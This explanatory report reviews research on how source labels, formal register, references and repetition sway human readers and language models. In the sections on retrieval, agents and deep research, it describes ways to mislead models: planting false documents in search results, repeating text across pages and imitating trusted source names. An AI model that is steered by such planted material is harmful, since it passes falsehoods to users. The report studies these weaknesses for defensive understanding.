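# Authoritative tone, citations and formatting as credibility shortcuts in language models

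## How people decide whom to believe, and what counts as a shortcut

An authority cue is any feature of a text that suggests a trustworthy source, such as a professional title, an institution's name, a reference, an expert tone or a formal layout. People rely on these cues because hardly anyone can check most of what they read. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also process and assess huge amounts of text, and researchers have begun to measure how much the same cues change the models' output. Research on how the cues affect people is much older, and psychologists were running experiments on the prestige of a speaker's name in the 1930s.

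Relying on a cue is often sensible. For example, the doses listed in a drug leaflet are more likely to be right if the leaflet carries a hospital's name. But a cue is a credibility shortcut when it sways a judgement more than its link to truth warrants.

Language models commonly weigh other people's text in three jobs. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a user's question, such as web pages, company files or medical notes, and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers from them. When the documents contradict each other, the answer depends on which passage the model relies on. A model judge, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", scores one or more answers to a question or picks the better one. Researchers and companies use such judges where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. A reward model also scores answers, but developers train it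 for that purpose on preference data, which records which of two answers a human or a model preferred. They then use its scores to train another model.

The damage from a shortcut depends on what the model is used for. When a model answering a question gives too much weight to a retrieved web page, it spoils one answer. When a model judging other systems makes the same mistake, it distorts the whole ranking. The error spreads further with a reward model, because training pushes another model towards whatever earns high scores, and a small bonus for confident layout can end up shaping everything that model writes.

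### Who says it, what it says, how it looks

Credibility has no agreed definition. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 papers on assessing credibility by computer and found ambiguous and inconsistent terms throughout. It separates source-level credibility from content-level credibility. This report needs to split the content level further, into what a text claims and how it is worded.

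Source credibility depends on whether the person or body making a claim knows the subject and is honest about it. Researchers usually manipulate it by adding a source label, a short statement of who a text comes from, without changing the text itself. Message credibility depends on whether a text's claims are plausible and supported by the reasons given. Surface credibility depends on how a text looks and sounds, including its layout, typography, length and register (its manner, such as clinical, legal, academic or casual).

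A notice might state that a footbridge can carry twenty people. An engineer's signature under it bears on source credibility and a load calculation bears on message credibility, while the letterhead and the heading "Structural assessment" are surface features. References are harder to classify. A reference at the end of a sentence is a surface feature until somebody looks it up. It then counts as part of the message if the work exists and supports the sentence, but if the work was never written, the reference only makes the sentence look scholarly.

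### Experiments on human readers

The best-known demonstration that the same words persuade more when they are attributed to a more trusted source comes from Yale. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a history course a booklet of four articles on disputed questions, including whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription and whether a practical atomic submarine could yet be built. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source, which varied between booklets. The same submarine article was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. In a seemingly unrelated survey five days earlier, about 94 percent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1 percent had said the same of *Pravda*.

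Sixty-one students attended all three sessions of the experiment, giving 244 readings of an article. Opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0 percent of cases under trusted names (shifts towards it minus shifts away), compared with 6.6 percent under distrusted names. The names affected acceptance but not comprehension, as students did about equally well on a factual quiz, with 84.0 percent correct for trusted names and 81.5 percent for distrusted ones. The names also affected how students judged the reasoning. Among students who did not already agree with an article, half thought its facts justified its conclusion when it was attributed to a trusted source, compared with 36.7 percent when it was attributed to a distrusted one. The effect varied by article. The submarine article showed a gap of 36 points between the two names, while an article on the future of cinemas did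 slightly better under a gossip columnist's name than under that of *Fortune* magazine.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The net shift from the students' original opinions was 12.3 percent for trusted sources and 14.0 percent for distrusted ones. Psychologists call the delayed rise for distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students no longer thought of the source spontaneously when the topic came up, so it no longer kept them from accepting an argument they had learned but at first rejected. Forgetting the names does not explain the effect well, because more than half of the students in every group could still name the source.

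This experiment has two gaps that matter for later work on machines. It had no unlabelled version of the articles, so Hovland and Weiss conceded in a footnote that they could not tell whether trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names had made them less so. It also did not show that the students were wrong. A medical journal is better evidence about antihistamines than a mass-market picture magazine, so it is reasonable for a reader to give it more weight.

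Later psychologists asked when readers rely on the source's name and when they rely on the argument. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic reading, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic reading, in which they apply a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". Rules of thumb save effort but are wrong more often, so she expected people to drop them when the outcome mattered. In her first experiment, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the proposal at a later session responded to the number of arguments. The disagreeable administrator shifted their opinions by 3.28 points on a 15-point scale with six arguments and by 0.48 with two. Students who expected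 to discuss a different topic responded to the administrator's likability, shifting by 2.59 points when he was likable and 1.18 when he was not.

The statistics behind this pattern are weaker than its later fame suggests. Each effect was significant within its own group of students, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p-values of 0.24 and 0.25). A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did produce a significant difference between groups. Chaiken compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. When the proposed change was years away, the single argument was much more persuasive, 4.68 points to 2.18. When the change was imminent, the five arguments were ahead, 3.73 to 2.78, but chance could explain that margin.

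Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, spotted a flaw in counting arguments. Six reasons look like more than two even to somebody who is not following them, so the number of arguments is itself a cue. They kept the number at eight and varied the quality. At the University of Missouri, 145 undergraduates heard a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject. The strong version offered statistics and other data, and the weak version offered opinions and anecdotes. Half of the students learned that a class at a local high school had prepared the underlying report, and half that the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education had, under a Princeton professor. The change would come either next year, and so hit the listeners, or in ten years. Attitudes to the examination,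 in standardised scores where higher means more favourable, came out like this:

| When the exam would start, and quality of arguments | Carnegie Commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who heard no recording scored −0.18. Among those who did hear one, students with something at stake followed the arguments and almost entirely ignored the Commission. Students with nothing at stake relied mostly on the source. In their case, weak arguments from the Commission even scored higher than strong ones from the school class, though that difference was not statistically significant. This pattern is the core of what psychologists call dual-process accounts of persuasion, in which people take a central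 route through the arguments or a peripheral route through cues, depending on their motivation and ability.

The quality of the arguments students heard affected their ratings of the author's qualifications more than the named source did. They rated the author 6.8 out of 11 when the source was given as the Commission and 5.7 when it was given as the school class. Whichever source was named, they rated the author higher when the arguments were strong (7.6) than when they were weak (4.9).

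Language models don't have exams to take, so the explanation based on personal stakes does not apply to them as it stands. The experimental design still does, and pairing both good and bad arguments with both good and bad sources remains the clearest way to see whether a judgement follows the argument or the source.

The studies so far varied the name on a text. Surface features such as design and tone are harder to isolate, and the largest early study of them, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), did not try to. In it, 2,684 people each assessed two live websites on a similar topic, from a pool of 100 sites, and commented on their credibility. Of the 2,440 comments, 46.1 percent mentioned the look of the design (layout, typography, font size, colours), 14.3 percent the accuracy of the information, 9.0 percent the tone of the writing and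 8.8 percent the identity of whoever ran the site. Fewer than 1 percent mentioned a privacy policy, although people in an earlier poll of 1,500 American internet users had called such things vital. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance specialists assessed the sites in their own fields and cared far less about appearance and more about the breadth and quality of the information.

These percentages are based on what people wrote in their comments. Nobody redesigned a site to measure whether its rating changed, and a visitor who knows nothing about pensions will find it easier to comment on a colour scheme than on an error. Good design also cost money in 2002, so it was some evidence that a real organisation was behind the page.

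Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, ran an experiment on a single surface feature, the presence of an equation. He was a mathematician who had moved into social science, and he suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. He showed 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online labour market, the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence presenting a mathematical model to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

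The abstract with the equation scored an average of 4.7 points higher out of 100, a modest effect equal to just over a fifth of the standard deviation of people's rating differences. People with degrees in the humanities or social sciences gave it 6.6 extra points, and a mixed group from education and other fields gave it 13.9. Those from mathematics, science and technology gave it 1.3 points less, a difference indistinguishable from zero. More experience of reading research did not weaken the effect. Participants with over 100 research reports behind them showed it at least as strongly as those with 10 to 100. Eriksson noted that he had not tested mathematical skill directly, and that something else about the groups might explain the contrast.

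His result comes closer to demonstrating an error than anything in the Yale data. An equation may well be a fair sign of rigour in general, but anyone able to read this one could see that it was meaningless, and readers who could not read it gave credit for it anyway.

### When trusting an expert is rational

In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) argue that the same medical advice should carry more weight from a doctor than from an anonymous blog, and that probability theory shows how much more. They reject, as a general rule, the traditional textbook view that an appeal to authority is a fallacy because an argument should stand on its own.

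The tool is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the belief before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. It measures the evidence's diagnostic value, which is how much more often a cue accompanies true claims than false ones. A ratio of 1 means that the cue should not change the belief. A ratio below 1 means that the cue counts against the claim, as when a source is more likely to endorse a false claim than a true one.

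Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 0.2 probability of being true, so the prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. An expert then endorses the claim. If such experts endorse 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 9. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. The reader is therefore justified in moving from doubting the claim to thinking it more likely true than not, based only on the expert's word.

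If anyone can type a mark of expertise, such as "Dr" in a username or a line reading "reviewed by specialists", dishonest people will use it, and so will people who are simply mistaken. If the mark accompanies 60 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, the posterior odds to 0.375 and the probability to 0.27. A reader who still answers 0.69 has taken a shortcut by treating the mark as six times as diagnostic as it is. Someone who stays near 0.2 after a real expert has spoken makes the opposite mistake and disregards good evidence, as would a language model that ignored every source label.

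The percentages in the example come from a simple model of testimony by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, it endorses a true claim with probability r + (1 − r)/2 and a false one with probability (1 − r)/2, so the likelihood ratio is (1 + r)/(1 − r). The ratio is 9 for a source that the reader thinks is 80 percent likely to be reliable, and 1.5 for one at 20 percent.

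Readers can also use a claim to judge its source. When the 80 percent source endorses the doubtful claim, the reader should raise the claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.69 and lower the source's reliability from 0.8 to about 0.62, because coin-tossers endorse unlikely claims more often than reliable sources do. Collins and colleagues found that people do something similar. They asked participants to rate claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Surprising claims made their sources seem less reliable, and perceived reliability affected how much a claim changed participants' beliefs. The Missouri students who inferred the author's qualifications from the quality of the arguments reasoned similarly.

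Bayesian and dual-process accounts differ on how a source affects belief. Older dual-process accounts treat the source mostly as a fallback for people who are not motivated to think. In more recent versions, as Collins and colleagues summarise them, careful readers also use the source as evidence, but its effect is simply added to that of the arguments. On the Bayesian account the two multiply, so a reliable source strengthens a good argument more than it strengthens a weak one. Hahn and colleagues report two experiments in which people's ratings showed this multiplicative pattern. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) presents a fuller model with separate terms for an expert's knowledge and trustworthiness. Ratings in two further experiments were broadly consistent with its numerical predictions.

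Ratings that are broadly correct still leave plenty of room for shortcuts, since they can rise and fall in the right places and yet be too high. The Missouri results don't refute the Bayesian view, because a student who has listened closely to eight arguments about an examination can judge them directly, and then it hardly matters who wrote them.

The test is hard to apply to real cases because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of most cues. No one has counted, for example, how often numbered bibliographies accompany true and false claims on the web. Labels that an experimenter attaches at random are worthless within the experiment, but readers who have not been told this may reasonably give them the weight they deserve outside it. A label's strong effect therefore does not prove that readers are taking a shortcut. Relying on a cue can safely be called a shortcut when the cue is visibly empty,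 like Eriksson's equation; when the reader has other evidence that ought to outweigh it; or when the cue takes no effort to fake. That last condition applies more often than it did in 2002, because a language model can now supply expert tone and tidy layout for any claim.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, follow Bayesian principles. They gave the models science questions with evidence that contained the correct answer, and attributed that evidence either to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post or private individual. Both models stated higher confidence when the source was reputable, as the theory requires, but their accuracy did not always rise as well. Because a language model had generated the evidence, the two versions could also differ in wording and detail, so the comparison does not isolate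 the effect of the source.

### What an experiment has to control

A test of whether the source affects belief has to hold the content fixed, which the Yale experiment did in 1951 by printing the same articles under different names. This is harder with language models, because a model may have already seen the facts in training and may respond to small differences in style. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) dealt with both problems in *Whose Facts Win?*, a study of retrieval. They wrote pairs of records about fictional people, buildings and companies. The records in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. They set the records out as plain tables so that prose style could not affect the result. Then they attributed one table to an invented newspaper and the other to an invented social media user, and asked the model for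 the disputed detail.

Adding a label also adds words, and extra words can change a model's output whatever they mean. The experiment therefore needs a neutral note in the same place that conveys no authority. Schuster and colleagues used "No source available" for this, and also ran every pair with no source information at all. They measured the probability a model gives to one answer when both tables have labels, minus the probability it gives to that answer when neither does. Eriksson's study had no neutral addition to compare against. His unaltered abstracts had no extra sentence, so a sentence of irrelevant prose might have raised the ratings too. An extra condition with such a sentence would have shown whether it did.

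Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever is labelled A, regardless of content. If the trusted source always comes first, this position bias will look like deference to authority. Running each comparison twice with the positions swapped corrects for this, because a model that always picks the first option then shows no source preference on average. Schuster and colleagues did this for all 7,440 of their pairs. Across their 13 models, those with a stronger position bias tended to show a weaker measured source preference, and the researchers concluded that their estimates were, if anything, too low.

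Results also depend on what the experimenter records. Fogg's website visitors hardly ever mentioned the privacy policies that people in the poll had called vital. Similarly, the preferences models state can differ from those they show when answering questions. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the reply was significantly opposed to the preference in their answers in 38 of 195 comparisons. For a system that answers questions from documents, the preference in its answers is the one that affects users.

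The remaining control is for noise. Most systems pick each word partly at random, so a judge that sees the same input twice may return different verdicts. Schuster and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly. Where a company does not disclose those probabilities, the experimenter has to repeat the unaltered question and count how often the verdict changes. Two common measures include these random changes: the flip rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a cue is added, and the robustness rate, which is the share of judgements that stay the same. Suppose a judge choosing between two answers has a 90 percent chance of getting each item right, independently on each run. If it were asked everything twice with no cue, its flip rate would be 10 percent and its robustness rate 82 percent. If an authority cue then produced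 a flip rate of 12 percent, only about two points of that could be due to the cue.

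## Web passages that contradict each other

When someone asks a chatbot whether aspartame is linked to cancer, it searches the web and finds pages that support opposite answers. Two studies have tested what makes a model's reply follow one passage over another. In the first, making a web page look more scholarly did not make models more likely to follow it. In the second, the name of the source swayed every model. The two experiments varied different things, so their results do not contradict each other.

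### Writing style with the source hidden

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduced ConflictingQA, a dataset built from contentious yes-or-no questions, such as "Are bees the most important pollinators?". The researchers turned each question into two opposed statements, searched Google for both, and kept the few hundred words of each page most relevant to the question. Two language models labelled each passage as supporting yes or no, and the researchers dropped any passage on which the labels differed. This left 238 questions and 2,208 passages for LLaMA-2 Chat, an open model from Meta.

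The model then received a question with one passage for yes and one for no, and had to answer from those texts alone. A passage's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model's answer agrees with it. For a passage p that supports yes on question q:

WR(p, q) = (1 / |N|) × Σ 1[f(p, n, q) = yes], summed over every n in N

Here N is the set of passages supporting no, |N| is their number, and f(p, n, q) is the model's answer to q when given p and n. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. If the model's answer agrees with a passage against six of its eight opponents, that passage has a win rate of 0.75. Wan and colleagues ran each pairing in both orders and used only passages with at least five opponents. They also asked the models to rate each passage's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, but the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates.

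They first checked which properties of the unedited passages were associated with winning. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary were not. Positive sentiment and predictable wording had small effects that differed between models. The best predictor was the passage's similarity to the question, which a separate program calculated by converting both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. Similarity was strongly related to win rate in every model except GPT-4.

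A correlation like this cannot show cause, because pages that stick to the question may also argue better. So the researchers edited passages, using Anthropic's small model Claude Instant for the rewriting, and measured the win rates again. Some edits added scientific references, technical language, a more neutral tone or extra information. Others made the passage look more relevant. The simplest of these added the line "The following text is about the question" at the top, followed by the question. A neutral control added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with the control, the scholarly edits had no effect or lowered the win rate, while the line stating the question raised it substantially.

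That line is a shortcut, though not an authority cue. It contains no information about aspartame and anyone can type it, so it doesn't help a model judge whether the passage is right. Another successful edit added a single sentence stating the passage's position. Its effect is harder to interpret, because it may simply have made a vague passage clearer. Relevance is also sometimes a good reason to favor a passage. A model asked whether coral snakes live in Africa might receive one passage about Old World species and another about North American ones. These don't really conflict, and the model should favor the one that fits the question.

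The negative finding about style needs more caution. A small model rewrote whole paragraphs and may have damaged some of the arguments. A neutral tone can also soften a claim, which puts a passage at a disadvantage when the model must choose between yes and no. All five models date from 2023, and they were given two passages at a time, while a real system might supply ten. Wan and colleagues had also removed web addresses, dates and page headings, so a government page and a blog differed only in their text.

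*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) found that relevance also matters in live search. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about American home internet to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days and collected 396,188 citations. When they compared pages of the same website, a page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better received 15.5 percent more citations. Author details, outbound links and machine-readable markup had no reliable effect. When they didn't account for the website, author details appeared to increase citations by 14.9 percent, but only because websites that use them are cited more anyway.

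This is more a parallel than a replication. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned, and matching the question helped a page mainly at the search stage, before the model had any conflict to resolve. Some of the advantage of relevant pages therefore comes from being found in the search.

### Source names with the style removed

Schuster and colleagues did the reverse with their plain tables of invented facts. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The invented sources were of four kinds: government bodies, such as the civil registry of a fictional town; newspapers; private individuals with common American names; and social media users whose handles combined random words and digits.

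Their measure, written as a formula, is:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A | ...) is the probability the model gives answer A, out of the two answers. If it gives A 50 percent when the tables are unlabelled, and 70 percent when table A is labelled as coming from a registry and table B from a username, the source preference for that pair is 20 percentage points. The overall preference for one kind of source over another is the average across all pairs.

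All 13 models favoured a table with any source over one marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. When both tables had sources, each model's preferences formed a consistent ranking, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order was government, newspapers, then individuals, with private persons and social media users roughly level. Giving the models a third option, "Can't be answered", left the order unchanged in 11 models. Most of them rarely took that option, even though it was the only justified answer when no sources were given.

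Differences between sources of the same kind had smaller or odder effects. The models leaned towards newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. An academic title, which raises a person's credibility among human readers, made only a slight difference. That may be appropriate, since a doctorate doesn't help someone know a stranger's nationality or where a company has its headquarters.

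These results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues, because a model can ignore the references on an anonymous page and still favour a registry over a username. The amount of competing evidence also differed greatly. ConflictingQA's passages had hundreds of words of argument, so a few references added little. The tables gave no reason to choose one value over the other, so even a cue too weak to outweigh an argument can affect the choice there.

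### Whether favouring the registry is an error

When nothing else is known, a language model should give a civil registry's entries more weight than a stranger's post, because recording people's details is the registry's job. Suppose a reader thinks the registry is 80 percent likely to be reliable and the stranger 20 percent. Under the coin-tossing model of testimony, their likelihood ratios are 9 and 1.5. Because they support opposite answers, the reader divides one by the other, which gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the registry, or 86 percent. That is 36 percentage points above an even split, so a source preference of that size would be correct.

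The 80 and 20 percent are made up, and nobody has measured the real values. Schuster and colleagues decline to say how models ought to rank sources. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account of them. It also matters who attaches the label. Retrieval software can take a source's name from the web address, which is difficult to forge, whereas anyone can write the words "Civil Registry" in a page.

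### When the weaker source repeats itself

Repetition is a cleaner test because the correct response doesn't depend on how reliable a registry is. Schuster and colleagues took conflicts between a government body and a social media user and added a second copy of the user's table under the same username. The copy is not new evidence, so it shouldn't have changed the odds, but all the models switched to the repeated answer. The average source preference moved by 30.04 points.

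Two other versions show that repeating the text matters more than the number of people behind it. When two different users each had their own copy of the table, the shift was 33.90 points, hardly more than when one user appeared twice. When the same two users shared a single table, with both names in its header, the shift was 6.17 points and the models still favoured the government source. These two versions contain the same information and should have produced the same answer. On the figures used above, a second independent user would cut the odds in favour of the registry from 6:1 to 4:1, which still leaves the registry well ahead.

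Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate when someone encounters it again. Someone who wants to plant a falsehood in a retrieval system's answers may not need to imitate a government agency if posting the same text on several pages works as well.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. The instruction strengthened the original preferences, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

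Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, using a frozen copy of it as a teacher. They gave the model conflicts in which one table appeared twice, and penalised it when its answer probabilities differed from those the teacher gave when each table appeared once. A second, lighter penalty kept its behaviour on ordinary conflicts close to the teacher's. The training examples involved only newspapers and private persons, so government bodies and social media users appeared only in the tests.

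Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent in conflicts between a government source and an unlabelled table, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The preference for the government source also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the untrained model had favoured the government by only 3.4 points, so there was little preference to preserve. The method is also untested on ordinary prose, where a system should discount copied passages but not similar passages that report the same event separately.

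Newer models may be less prone to this. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses artificial problems for which the correct posterior can be calculated, and compares responses to a new report and to a verbatim copy of an old one. Claude Opus 5.5's responses to the two differed by 0.5084, against a correct difference of 0.5081, and it treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. This shows that a current model can distinguish new evidence from repeated evidence, although doing so is easier in problems designed around double counting than in a set of search results.

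### Real outlets and online shops

Experiments with invented sources leave out the effect of a source's reputation. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) used real sources to study what they call latent source preferences, tendencies to favour certain outlets, journals or shops that only become visible in a model's choices. They focused on agents, models that carry out tasks such as searching and selecting on a user's behalf. They gave 12 models pairs of items with the same meaning but different source names, and asked which was better by some standard of quality, such as which news story had higher journalistic standards.

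Most of the larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were similar. The preferences also varied by subject, which is sensible. The models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 percent of comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but in only 19 percent for papers on computer vision. They picked Best Buy, an electronics chain, 97 percent of the time for electronics and 51 percent for groceries.

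Other choices are harder to defend. Some models treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years, and some favoured news accounts with fewer followers. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when shown its name, but 53 percent, little better than chance, when shown its X handle. A model this sensitive to how a source's name is written could also choose a source that imitates the name.

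When two stories have the same content, a model can choose only by the outlet's name, so preferring one outlet is no more an error than preferring the registry. In a second test, Khan and colleagues used real articles that differed in content. The articles came from AllSides, a news aggregator that collects coverage of the same event from outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right, and the models had to choose one article for each of 3,855 events. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the names. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, and articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. The apparent political preference about content is therefore partly a preference about outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced this preference and sometimes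 strengthened it.

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined political bias in the citations that models generate. They warn that particular media outlets could disproportionately influence what users of generative search engines see.

Whether a model's preference for a source leaves the user worse off depends on what the model passes over. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences in real web searches for products, hotels and research papers, with 12 models acting as agents on 4,822 requests. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others. For example, ten favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

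Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, the median agent took the worse item 68 percent of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2 percent of the time. For pairs of websites that the agents neither clearly favoured nor clearly avoided, the figure was 19 percent.

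The items in these pairs could still differ in ways that the requirements did not capture. To isolate the effect of the source's name, the researchers swapped the displayed sources of equally suitable items without changing the titles or descriptions. Every model chose the same item more often when it was shown with a favoured source. For shopping, the difference ranged from 19.2 points with GPT-5.4-nano to 64.7 with Llama-4-Maverick. Newer models were no less affected by the source, and within the Qwen and Llama families they had stronger preferences than older ones.

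A training experiment by Song and colleagues suggests one way such preferences arise. They invented pairs of shops with names like Kelto and Varnis and trained three small models on preference data in which the preferred answer always chose the product that better met the request. In one version, a particular shop sold the better product in 80 percent of the pairs, so its name was useful evidence during training, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The trained models then had to choose between two equally suitable products. They picked that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time, although its name should not have mattered. When the shop had sold the better product in half of the training pairs, they picked it about half of the time.

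The training rewarded only choosing the better product, but the name became a credibility shortcut because it usually went with the better product. Training on balanced data also removed an existing preference for Amazon. The three models chose it over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54 to 63 percent of equal pairs before training and in 50 to 52 percent afterwards.

A shop's name matters more when information is missing. When a request set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some agents justified their choice by saying that the favoured shop was usually cheap, which is a reasonable guess if it really is. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 points. Even then, Qwen3.5-27B still picked the favoured shop in more than nine cases out of ten. Telling the agents that the web address had nothing to do with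 price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7.4 to 22.5 points, though this only replaces one assumption with another.

### Newer tests of style

Studies from 2026 test the effect of writing style again with stronger models, and their results are more mixed than those from 2024. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. They devised a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. A language model then wrote supporting documents in four styles, under the names of institutions with high, medium or low authority. The researchers inserted these documents into the search results and counted the final reports that endorsed the false conclusion. No report endorsed it when the documents were absent.

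They ran two open-source agent programs with three different models each, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. With three documents per task, the percentages of reports that endorsed the false conclusion were:

| Style of the documents and authority of the institution | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper, high | 61.0 | 54 |
| Blog, high | 53.0 | 41 |
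| News article, high | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post, high | 37.5 | 28 |
| Research paper, medium | 57.7 | 46 |
| Research paper, low | 46.2 | 8 |

A research paper was more effective than a social media post in every system. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that scholarly style has no effect, because Wan and colleagues added references to an otherwise unchanged web page, while the documents here were written separately for each style. A research paper has room for methods and figures that a post lacks, so its extra influence may come from its content as well as its appearance. A paper also suggests researchers and a journal even when no name is attached, so this comparison mixes style with source, which the earlier experiments had kept separate.

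Some of the false conclusions concerned an invented method or event, and other web pages are unlikely to deny something that nobody has heard of. The three models behind the open-source agents had already identified the documents as misleading. They were among five models that checked each document individually with the help of a search engine, and Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The same models then endorsed the false conclusions in half or more of their reports.

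Repetition had less effect than in the tests with tables. One document misled the open-source agents in 54.7 percent of reports, and five misled them in 58.3 percent. Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to repetition, with its rate rising from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, came closer to changing only the register. They started with 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five of their models could answer. A language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer, then rewrote it in a casual register such as a social media post, a medium one such as an encyclopedia article, and a formal one such as a scientific article. The tested models received the document as part of a practical request, such as drafting an official leaflet.

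Of the five models, only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reacted strongly to the register, carrying out fewer of the requests when the document looked more formal and authoritative. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Chinese models changed little. Luo and colleagues suspect that the formal versions contained more detail, which would give a model more to object to. A model can also refuse a task without disbelieving the document, so these figures don't translate into win rates.

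The more formal the document, the less clearly the models separated its claims from their own additions in their output. Whether they flagged a false claim depended more on what it said than on how formal the document was. They objected to almost all of the least plausible documents, but to only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

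## Wrong answers endorsed by an expert or a verified source

In the experiments with invented registries and newspapers, the models had only the source label to go on, but they can often answer trivia and exam questions unaided. Several recent studies take such questions, add a line in which somebody endorses a wrong answer without arguing for it, and count how often the model abandons its own answer.

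### Hints from students and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Expert*, tested whether a wrong hint harms a model's answers more when it comes from someone of higher rank. They gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions from one dataset of algebra problems, one of law exams and two of medical exams. Each subject had four ranks of endorser. In medicine, these were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician, and in algebra they ranged from a high-school student to a professor. Each question appeared without a hint, with a hint endorsing the right answer, and with a hint endorsing a wrong one.

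One of the 11 was an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on R1's output. It scored 54.3 percent without a hint on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one from a physician lowered it by 35.6. The physician's hint also made the model more confident, lowering its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the answers, by 0.261. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning lost 1.3, 3.0, 9.7 and 37.9 points as the rank of the hint's source rose, with most of the loss coming at the last step, from resident to physician.

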